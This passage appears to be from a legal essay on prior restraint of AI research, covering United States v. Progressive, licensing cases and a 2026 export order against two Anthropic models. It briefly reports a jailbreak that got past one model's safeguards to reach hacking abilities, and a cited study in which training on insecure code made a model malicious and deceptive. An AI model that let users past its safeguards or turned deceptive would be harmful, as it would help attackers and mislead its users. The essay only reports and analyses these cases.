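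The agency would probably fail to prove that the harm is immediate. It has known about the problem since March and can apparently turn the model off, so it controls much of the danger. If it could prove that the system was the only protection for a station under attack that week, a judge might order the company to withhold the appendix, but nothing else, until engineers had fixed the fault. The company could avoid much of the dispute by offering the agency a short, fixed period to make repairs.

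These rules should protect the company's report, though the agency might argue that they cover newspapers and not companies promoting their products. One of the two decisions that the unsigned opinion in *New York Times* quotes, *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), concerned leaflets that a neighbourhood group handed out about a property dealer. White noted that federal regulators often restrict what businesses may say, and a false advertisement for a model would get much less protection. But this report is hardly an advertisement, because in it the company admits that its own product fails and criticises an agency for using it.

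The agency would have a stronger argument if the company had signed a secrecy agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. A developer that learned about power stations from classified briefings could face a similar claim over those details. That reasoning would be harder to apply to results from tests the company designed and ran itself with public information.

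Even a weak case can win the agency a short delay. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a campaign group, complains in *The case for ignoring censorship orders* that lower courts still issue orders against the press despite nearly a century of contrary Supreme Court decisions. A judge may want to block the report for a few days to read the evidence, as Harlan thought courts should be able to do. The Fifth Circuit reasoned in much the same way about the gun files in *Defense Distributed*. But a week can matter a great deal if the agency is about to renew its contract or Congress is about to vote on it. A judge who grants a short delay should limit it to the appendix and set an end date.

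If the company wins and publishes, it could still face prosecution. The Supreme Court has long read "national defense" broadly enough to cover activities of national preparedness, and prosecutors might argue that protecting power stations is one of them. They would have to prove to a jury that the report contained information covered by the statute and that the company had the required state of mind. The company's lawyers should examine the appendix carefully even if they are sure no court would ban it.

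## Judging a secrecy order on technical research: United States v. Progressive

Unlike the Pentagon Papers, which were a history, a technical article may teach readers to do something dangerous, and Congress may have given judges the power to stop its publication. Both were true in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge barred a magazine from printing parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. Lawyers for an agency that wanted to keep an AI research paper secret would start with that case.

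### Morland's article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its editors thought official secrecy kept Americans from properly debating nuclear weapons, and they commissioned an article from Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken a few science courses in college and held no security clearance. Over six months he toured weapons plants and interviewed employees, with permission from the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons programme. He combined what he learned with published material to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government did not argue that he had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen them.

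According to Warren (1979), the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the dispute began on February 27, 1979, when an editor at the magazine sent the article to the department and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret by statute and offered to help rewrite that portion so the magazine could publish the rest. The editors refused, and on March 7 their lawyer announced that they would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Warren barred publication until he could hold a hearing.

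### Secret from birth

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified. It prohibits anyone from disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. It also allows the government to ask a court for an injunction to prevent a violation.

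Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that particular information should be secret. President Carter's 1978 classification order generally did not let agencies classify private research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the result. President Obama's 2009 order similarly covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the subject alone can make information secret. In a brief quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the government said it made no difference if Morland had worked out some of the information himself, because such information was "classified at birth". On that reading, a physicist who discovers a weapon principle independently may not safely publish it until officials release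 it.

The magazine argued that Congress had gone too far by making everything in the category secret, regardless of its origin or how easily people could find it. It cited *United States v. Heine* (1945), about a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogues and conversations. The appeals court had held that the Espionage Act did not cover information that anyone could lawfully collect. The government answered that combining scattered facts could create a secret that none of them revealed alone. AI researchers would face the same argument, since combining several published techniques in a paper may achieve something that none of them does separately.

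### A battle of affidavits

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore for the government that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article. The Secretaries of State and Defense swore that publication would help more countries acquire hydrogen bombs. For the defence, Theodore Postol, a physicist at one of the Energy Department's own laboratories, said that a competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's record of the case, prints extracts from both sides. One defence expert said that a reader could work out everything in the article from well-known physical principles. A government expert replied that the published material would not necessarily lead anyone to derive all the essential principles.

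Warren had to choose between these experts without hearing either side question them. He considered appointing his own panel but decided it would only add more opinions. Morland and the editors could not help much either, because they had refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign secrecy agreements. Their lawyers read the classified affidavits but could not tell their clients what was in them.

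That procedure was inadequate for the decision. The central question was whether the information was already public, and Morland knew best where he had found it. In an AI case, a judge should let the researcher's security-cleared experts question the government's experts, and should make the government disclose as much of its evidence to the researcher as it safely can.

### The injunction

On March 26 Warren concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and "move faster". He noted that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American explosion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the industrial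 demands he had just described could explain the small number equally well.

Warren then described a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, he would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which no court could undo. He also compared the article to the troop movements that *Near* had said the government could keep secret in wartime.

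Judge Warren did not want to issue the order. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged the parties to settle and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the parties a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to negotiate over the disputed passages. The magazine's lawyer said that its press freedom was not negotiable, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a New Zealand newspaper report. Warren then barred publication of any Restricted Data in the article until the case ended, but the magazine could print the rest.

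### How the information came out

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the secret was already public. A researcher had found two government reports on weapon design in the public section of a library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The reports had apparently been available there for several years. The government agreed that one of them revealed what it had called the essential secret. It said officials had declassified the reports by mistake and removed them as soon as they noticed.

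Warren refused to lift the injunction. He held that a mistaken release had not put the reports in the public domain, and dismissed newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as too speculative. He admitted that he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports.

That admission should have counted against the government, because the government had the burden of justifying the ban, and an order against one magazine does little good if foreign governments already have the information. Five years later, the Justice Department's own lawyers took a very different view of public information. In an Office of Legal Counsel memorandum on arms-export rules, *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), they wrote that they did not know how the government could "recapture" information one of its agencies had publicly released, and that they could not imagine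 a case in which the Constitution would allow limits on exporting information in the public domain.

The injunction lasted until September, when a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, made it pointless. Hansen had written to a senator describing what he had worked out from public sources, and had sent copies to several newspapers. The government got an order against one of them, a student newspaper at Berkeley, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on September 16. The government then dropped both cases. The October 1 entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, consists of little more than the word "dismissed". *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, and the Justice Department announced the following year that it would not prosecute.

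The Department of Energy nevertheless told Congress that the Act had been effective because judges had enforced it in both cases. Representative Paul McCloskey replied, "It didn't work", at a hearing described by the House Committee on Government Operations. He suggested that the threat of using the law was a more useful weapon than the law itself, and a department lawyer said this might very well be true.

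The committee also asked why the government had dropped its usual policy of refusing to comment on such articles. By suing, the government revealed that Morland was largely right. An agency that sued over an AI paper would have the same problem, because foreign laboratories would learn which of that month's many papers described a method that worked.

### Three differences from the Pentagon Papers

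Warren gave three reasons why the newspapers' victory in 1971 did not help *The Progressive*. The Pentagon Papers contained historical information three to twenty years old. He thought the government had shown no risk to national security in that case beyond some embarrassment. The "most vital difference", in his view, was that Congress had passed a statute covering Morland's information.

The statute answered Justices White and Marshall's objection that Congress had not authorised an injunction. But White had left open whether an injunction would be constitutional even with a statute, and Warren addressed that question only briefly. He found the Act neither vague nor too broad. He also held that its ban, which applies to anyone who "communicates, transmits or discloses" Restricted Data, covered magazines, although Justice Douglas had read "communicates" in the Espionage Act more narrowly.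 Warren then said he would have granted the injunction without any statute, which suggests that the statute mattered less than he claimed.

Technical content matters mainly to the argument about harm, because a reader can act on it. An article that contains it is still speech. By 1996 even the government had stopped disputing that Bernstein's academic paper on encryption was protected. On appeal in *Progressive*, the government argued that the First Amendment does not cover technical data, but the case ended before the court ruled on that argument.

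Warren also thought that the public did not need the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland replied that the details proved his point, since they showed that an outsider could find the supposed secret. Warren was probably right that most readers could have followed the debate without them, but a publisher should not have to show that readers need a passage. Warren's reasoning would also work badly for AI, because other researchers need the technical details to check a company's claim that its training method makes a model safe.

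Warren misdescribed the Pentagon Papers case, since Justice White had expected substantial damage and still voted for the newspapers. Justice Stewart had also required immediate damage that would "surely" follow, while Warren accepted a "likelihood" of it. A hydrogen bomb could do far graver harm than the Pentagon Papers, but Warren's own findings described a country that might get one somewhat sooner, after building a large industry. It is hard to call that harm immediate. No sixth country is known to have tested a hydrogen bomb in the decade after Morland's article appeared.

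Warren's argument about the disparity of risk deserves more respect, and people worried about advanced AI make a similar one. If a mistake could kill millions of people, a judge who insists on certainty may get it only after the disaster. But Warren compared how bad it would be to wrongly allow publication with how bad it would be to wrongly forbid it, and said very little about how likely each mistake was. By that reasoning, a frightening enough prediction would defeat any publisher, even if the prediction was almost certainly wrong. A judge can take the scale of a disaster into account and still require strong evidence that the particular publication would help to cause it.

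### The authority of an abandoned ruling

*Progressive* has much less legal authority than its fame suggests. Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which meant that he expected the government to win, and no final judgment or appellate ruling followed. Like the trial ruling in *Karn*, his decision does not bind other judges even in the same district. Mark and Scher understate this limit when they write that the decision does not bind courts outside the original court's jurisdiction. Parker's (2009) encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, says that the opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions, which is true only in the sense that lawyers can cite it and judges can find it persuasive.

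The ruling is also narrower than the government's theory. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that Warren did not expressly address whether information could be secret from birth, though it thought he had arguably accepted the idea. Warren read the article, compared it with public sources and made findings about the damage it would do. A government lawyer can therefore cite him to argue that technical information may be dangerous enough to suppress, but not that the government may suppress a whole category without proof of danger.

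### Classifying AI research

No statute makes AI research secret from the moment it is created, even if the research yields a powerful new way to train a language model. But agencies can classify their own AI work and work that contractors do for them, and the Atomic Energy Act still applies if an AI project produces information about nuclear weapons. A laboratory that tests whether its model can explain how to design a nuclear weapon might create Restricted Data by accident.

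Mark and Scher favour letting agencies classify private AI research. They compare advances in AI algorithms to nuclear science and cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Mark did most of the work, and the publisher's note to Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the work as a starting point, not the final word.

They concede that enforcing such a scheme could produce a classic prior restraint, and that the government would then need hard evidence of danger. In September 2025, they contrasted the known effects of nuclear bombs with the lack of any comparable demonstration for AI. They found no clear precedent for banning publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. A judge would have to look at the evidence available on the day of the order, which may be much stronger than it was in September 2025.

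Mark and Scher also suggest that there is no prior restraint until the government enforces the classification. That was true of the Pentagon Papers, because their classification did not stop the newspapers from printing them. But a statute that made it a crime to share AI research before an official released it would force a researcher to ask permission before speaking, and would restrain her even if no agency ever went to court.

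The nuclear definition would also be much too broad if Congress simply adapted it to AI. Every machine learning textbook and thousands of university lectures contain data on the design of AI models. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the House committee that Congress should exclude information from the Atomic Energy Act once the public knew it, even if officials had never declassified it. An AI statute would need at least that exception. It would also need a narrow list of dangerous subjects, a deadline for each official decision and a quick hearing at which the government had to prove its case.

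The debate over encryption shows that a badly chosen list could do harm. In 1978 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, suggested he would like powers over private cryptography similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act. Congress never granted them. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, pointed out that businesses already needed strong encryption to protect electronic data from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could harm national security. Secrecy about AI could do similar damage if it kept a method for finding software flaws from the people who repair them.

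### A method and a recipe

Suppose a university group writes two papers. One describes a general training method that lets a language model learn any skill from half the data. The other lists the exact steps for getting a popular open-weight model to write a program that disables one brand of pump used in water-treatment plants.

The second paper resembles the appendix in the power-station example, and the government could gather the same kinds of evidence about it. Government engineers could try the steps on a pump in a test plant, and find out how many towns use that pump and how long a repair would take. If the danger was serious and attackers were ready to use the information, a judge might order the group to leave out the steps until the manufacturer had fixed the pump. The group could still report that the model could write such a program. The order would be temporary, like a ban on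 publishing a troopship's sailing date until the ship arrives.

Banning the paper on the training method would be far harder to justify. The government would have to identify someone likely to misuse the method and show that they had enough data and computing power to do so. It would also have to prove that the resulting model would do serious damage that existing models could not, and that the damage would come too soon to prevent. Most people who used the method would build ordinary products, such as translation tools and tutoring programs.

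Officials would probably rely on Warren's argument that a delay can be important. He noted that physicists in the late 1930s overlooked an apparently elementary idea for about a year, and that Germany got its V-1 and V-2 weapons working too late to change the Second World War. A paper that saves a hostile government a year of work can matter, but officials would need evidence of how much time it would save. If other laboratories were likely to find the method within three months, a ban would delay its discovery by three months at most, and officials would have to explain what they could do in that time to prevent the harm.

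The result is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, because the general method gets more protection even though it might do more harm in the long run. A manufacturer can repair a pump, but a better training method can improve every later model. The best reason to accept this result is that general knowledge has the most lawful uses, and a judge is least able to check an official's prediction about it.

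### Advice from the government's own lawyers

Because a ban is hard to defend, officials may look for other ways to keep research secret. Suppose two groups independently discover the same training method. One is a private laboratory that adapts its models for the Defense Department under contract. The other is led by a professor with no federal funding or security clearance.

The professor could begin by citing the government's own legal advice. In *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* (May 1978), the Office of Legal Counsel told President Carter's science adviser that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional as applied to cryptographic ideas scientists had developed without government supervision or support. The rules required a licence before publication and lacked meaningful safeguards. The office reaffirmed its position in 1981 and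 1984.

In those later memoranda, the Office of Legal Counsel distinguished a company that helps a foreign enterprise develop sensitive technology from a university lecturer who merely has reason to think that a foreign listener may take the information home. The government can require a licence from the company, but generally not from the lecturer unless there are special circumstances, such as a grave and immediate threat to national security. The professor with the training method closely resembles the lecturer. The laboratory could rely on the same advice for research it funded itself, but not if it was teaching the method to a foreign arms manufacturer.

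The advice does not bind judges, and a later administration can withdraw it. Officials can also fail to follow it, as the State Department did when it treated Bernstein's academic paper as a munition fifteen years after the first opinion.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a much stronger power, but only over people who apply for a patent. If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. While the order lasts, the inventor gets no patent and may not reveal the invention.

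George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978 after his university applied for a patent on an encryption device. Wallerstein reports that the letter threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and gave no reason for the order. The government withdrew the order that June after protests and press coverage. Inman called it a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in public. He added that nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had published in an academic journal.

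The government uses this power often. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), but some cover private inventors' work in which the government has no property interest. Orders of this second kind made up 39 of the 132 new orders in 2017 (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

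An inventor can claim compensation, though the House Committee on Government Operations found this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and had denied ten. The committee also found that no court had yet tested the Act against the First Amendment. The government's best argument would be that applying for a patent is voluntary. That justifies refusing the patent, but it is a much weaker reason for forbidding the inventor to discuss the invention.

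The professor can avoid the Act by publishing the training method without patenting it, and the laboratory can do so by keeping the method a trade secret. If the laboratory does apply for a patent, its defence work may make a secrecy order more likely, especially if the contract gives the government an interest in the invention.

### Secrecy agreements and grant conditions

Officials have more control over a laboratory that is bound by a contract. Frank Snepp, the former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had promised. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book revealed no classified information. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement anyway and gave the government his profits. The government did not have to prove anything like the damage that Stewart had required it to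 prove in the Pentagon Papers case.

Reviewers and authors can still disagree about what an agreement covers. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos laboratory employee, sued when the government blocked parts of his book about his visits to China. His lawyers argued in a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2001) that officials were interpreting his secrecy agreement unconstitutionally. The Department of Energy dropped its objections after the parties agreed to delete or change some of the language, but the CIA still objected to other passages.

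At the private laboratory, employees with clearances would have to keep secret what they learned from classified briefings, and the contract might require the company to submit related papers for review. The government would have a harder time restricting a training method that other employees developed with the company's own money and public data, unless the company had promised to submit that work too. The company's lawyers should therefore separate the two kinds of work in the contract and in practice. If the same engineers use the same computers for both, the government can plausibly argue that classified information influenced a paper on the company-funded method.

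The professor never signed anything, so *Snepp* does not apply. That could change if the professor accepted a federal grant. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation approved a grant to Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. As Wallerstein recounts, the terms required Adleman to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to similar wording for a colleague, Ronald Rivest, and negotiated a different version. A researcher who dislikes such a condition can refuse the money, but that may be hard if no one else will fund the work.

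### Asking researchers to wait

Officials can also ask scientists not to publish. Scientists have sometimes agreed, or have withheld their work before anyone asked. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld results that would have helped nuclear research in Germany. One was a measurement of a material for reactors. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and spent the war pursuing a less practical alternative.

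Cryptographers tried a more formal review system after the dispute over Davida's device. A group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, recommended in the early 1980s that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, and an author who disagreed could ask a committee to review the suggested changes. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. By 1982, according to Wallerstein, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and everyone was satisfied with how those two cases ended. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

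The experiment worked in unusually easy conditions. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as they did, but still worried that one very important paper could slip through. AI has far more researchers, many of them outside the United States, and a reviewer would often struggle to predict what a general method will make possible.

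A voluntary system could still work for narrow problems. The professor might agree to delay publishing the steps for disabling the pump while the manufacturer repaired it. The laboratory might have an extra reason to agree, because it wants to keep its government contracts, but the same incentive could make it give in to requests that have little to do with safety. If officials threatened to cancel a contract or prosecute the author unless a paper was withdrawn, compliance would no longer be voluntary, and a court should treat the request as an attempt to censor the paper.

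## Judging a licence to release or share a model

A professor can refuse an official's request to hold back a paper, but under a licensing scheme the law forbids her to publish until the official approves. She may well get approval, but if the official is slow or never answers, she has to stay silent without the government having had to justify it to a judge.

A licence is therefore a different kind of prior restraint from the court orders in the Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases. In those cases, the government went to court and tried to prove that particular documents were dangerous. A licensing rule covers everyone who wants to do a certain thing, most of them harmless, and requires them to apply first. It is milder than a court order in one respect, because an applicant who meets the conditions can go ahead. Courts have allowed licences for films, parades and rallies where they would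 never have allowed a ban. But courts look closely at how officials decide, and they can strike down a scheme for its procedure alone, even if the government had good reason to refuse a particular applicant.

### A film the censors would have passed

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

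In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Justice William Brennan accepted that a state may ask to see films in advance, but only under three conditions:

1. The censor has to prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
2. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film. Until a judge rules, the restraint may only keep things as they are.
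3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland met none of them. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed with it had to bring the appeal. In the one reported case, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. Brennan explained that because "the censor's business is to censor", a board will be less alert to free speech than a judge. Few exhibitors will pay for a lawsuit over one film, so in practice the board's decision is final.

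The Court gave specific time limits for "short" in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971). It read a customs law on obscene imports as requiring the government to sue within 14 days of a seizure and the court to finish the case within 60 days of filing.

A deadline does little good if the official may refuse for any reason. In 1963 the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth led a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city commission could deny one whenever it thought public welfare, decency, good order, morals or "convenience" required it. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for any such licence. *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio mayor who decided which newspapers could put vending racks on the pavement, on any terms he thought reasonable.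 The Court let a newspaper challenge that power before the mayor had refused it anything. When an official has such broad discretion, a publisher may soften its coverage to stay in favour, leaving no refusal for a court to review.

### Licences that need fewer safeguards

Some licences that affect speech need fewer safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group that held rallies for legalising marijuana challenged the city's permit rule for large park events. The rule listed 13 grounds for refusal, such as a conflicting booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event, and none depended on what anyone planned to say. Officials had 14 days to answer, which they could extend to 28 by giving notice, and had to explain a refusal. The Supreme Court held that *Freedman* did not apply to a content-neutral rule of this kind. The city did not have to go to court to defend each refusal,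 but it still needed standards definite enough for a judge to review its decisions.

Mark and Scher hope to bring a licence for AI models under this exception. They argue that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power, and do not censor ideas. They contrast such tests with the censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which responds with a request to change the subject when users bring up the Tiananmen Square protests. But they admit that the line between conduct and ideas is blurry. A language model mostly produces text, and a rule against instructions for biological weapons is a rule about what the text says. Training can also have unintended side effects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and its responses became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A developer that retrains a model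 to pass a hacking test may also change the opinions it expresses.

They expect a real scheme to contain both kinds of test, and that seems right. An agency that checks whether a model can break into a network is judging what the model does. If the agency instead reads the model's answers about viruses and decides which ones reveal too much, its work is much closer to that of Maryland's board. A legislature cannot be sure which description a court will accept, so it would be safer to include all of *Freedman*'s safeguards from the start.

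### What the encryption rules lacked

Judge Patel applied *Freedman* to software in December 1996, in the second of her main rulings for Daniel Bernstein. The State Department's rules for licensing exports of encryption software set no time limit for a decision, did not provide prompt review by a judge, and did not require the department to go to court to defend a refusal. She held that these gaps made the scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint, so she did not have to decide whether Snuffle was dangerous.

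The government then moved encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules required officials to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President. But nothing limited how long the President could take, and the applicant still could not get ordinary review in court. Patel struck these rules down as well in August 1997, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her in 1999. The panel also objected that officials had "boundless discretion" because they could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests.

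That opinion no longer binds anyone, and the dissent would help a government lawyer. In *Lakewood*, the Court allowed challenges to a whole licensing scheme only where the licence has a close connection to expression. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought the encryption rule lacked that connection because people mostly use encryption code to encrypt things, so Bernstein could argue only that the rule was invalid as applied to him. The same objection is stronger for model weights, which even fewer people read.

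Trial courts have also let export rules on software stand. Mark and Scher cite *United States v. Alavi* (2008), in which an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors argued that code is speech. The judge refused to dismiss the charge.

### Drafting a licence for weights

Vagle's proposal to build First Amendment protections into a licensing scheme, whether or not weights are speech, is sensible. The protections are fairly easy for a competent agency to provide, and a court could strike down the whole scheme if they were missing. Mark and Scher name four protections: clear standards for approving or refusing a licence, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

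The fourth fits badly with the rest of their plan. They model an AI licence on the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, where a company must demonstrate safety before it may sell its product. But under *Freedman*, the censor must prove that the speech is unprotected. A drug company can run a trial for one disease, but nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help a criminal, so an agency that could refuse a licence for lack of proof could refuse every applicant.

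Congress could largely resolve the conflict by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the government to carry the burden of persuasion. Suppose a statute requires approval before anyone publishes the weights of a model that can break into a defended company network without human help. The agency publishes the test and the pass mark. The developer pays an independent laboratory to run the test and gives the agency the results. The agency then has 14 days to approve the release or file a case. In court, the agency must prove that the model meets the published definition and that releasing it would add materially to what attackers can already do. The judge has 60 days to rule, and the weights stay private in the meantime.

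If the agency misses its 14-day deadline, the developer may publish. People who fear catastrophic misuse have a serious objection to this rule, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, whereas Maryland could have stopped later showings of a film it had wrongly allowed. A longer deadline would help, since testing a model takes more work than watching a film, and a judge could extend it if the agency showed evidence of a specific danger. But the statute should still let the developer publish if the agency misses the deadline, since otherwise the deadline would do little to constrain the agency.

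The argument about irreversible harm does not support requiring a licence to open an API. A developer can switch an API off in minutes, so the government can usually wait for evidence of a problem before acting. Mark and Scher would also require licences for training and API access, but the case for advance approval is strongest for releasing weights.

They also doubt that agencies can move quickly enough, and think constraints on agency rulemaking may be a bigger obstacle to a licence than the First Amendment. Developers often release several models a year. If an agency spent two years writing a test for one generation of models, its standards would be definite but would no longer measure anything important.

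### Weights in the export rules

Congress has not enacted a licensing requirement like this one, but export controls already work as a licensing system for sending technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly covered chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. Exporters needed a licence for the weights of a closed model, meaning one with unpublished weights, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The rule exempted published weights. A company therefore needed permission to send its weights privately to a partner in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

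The exemption for publication makes more sense as a way to respect free speech than as a security measure, since publication reaches every adversary at once. Export rules have long excluded information that anyone can obtain, and under the exemption, someone in Bernstein's position who wanted to publish to the world would not have needed to ask for permission.

In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the classification for weights, only on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The classification was therefore still in the regulations when the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but BIS did not use it. Several accounts instead treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of the rule, and *A Kill Switch for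 Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) dates the repeal even earlier, to Trump's return to office.

### The letter of June 12

Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model for the general public. The company had built it on Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work, and had added safeguards to keep users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models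 for everyone, although the department had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE points out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the two models. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. After Bloomberg published the text on June 16, outsiders could see the legal basis, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines closely. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, by which BIS can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce cited as its authority a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology,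 and a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet it applied the order to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

The two sides gave very different accounts of what had gone wrong. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort after the company refused. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest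 AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a program's code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

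### Whether using a model is an export

A court might have ended the dispute without reaching the First Amendment, because Commerce can license only exports. Sending the weights abroad would clearly be an export. Giving a foreign employee in California access to them would also count, because the "deemed exports" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

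Ordinary customers never receive the weights, though. They send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that calling this a release of the model is a considerable stretch. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The agency has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein notes that the House felt the bill was necessary because the existing rules had not traditionally covered such access.

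Commerce's best answer is that distillation, the method Moonshot allegedly used to build K3, may eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. But software buyers can also, with effort, reverse-engineer object code into something like the source code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every customer's use of Fable one, even for tasks like drafting an e-mail.

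Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. An answer explaining how to build that software might then be an export itself. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the parties disputed. The theory also raises the First Amendment issue again, because the government would be licensing text based on what it explains.

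BIS's November rule took a more conventional approach to the same kind of problem. To stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, BIS requires a licence to export chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to such companies. The regulated export is the shipped hardware, so BIS did not have to treat each remote session as an export.

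### Whether the order restricted speech

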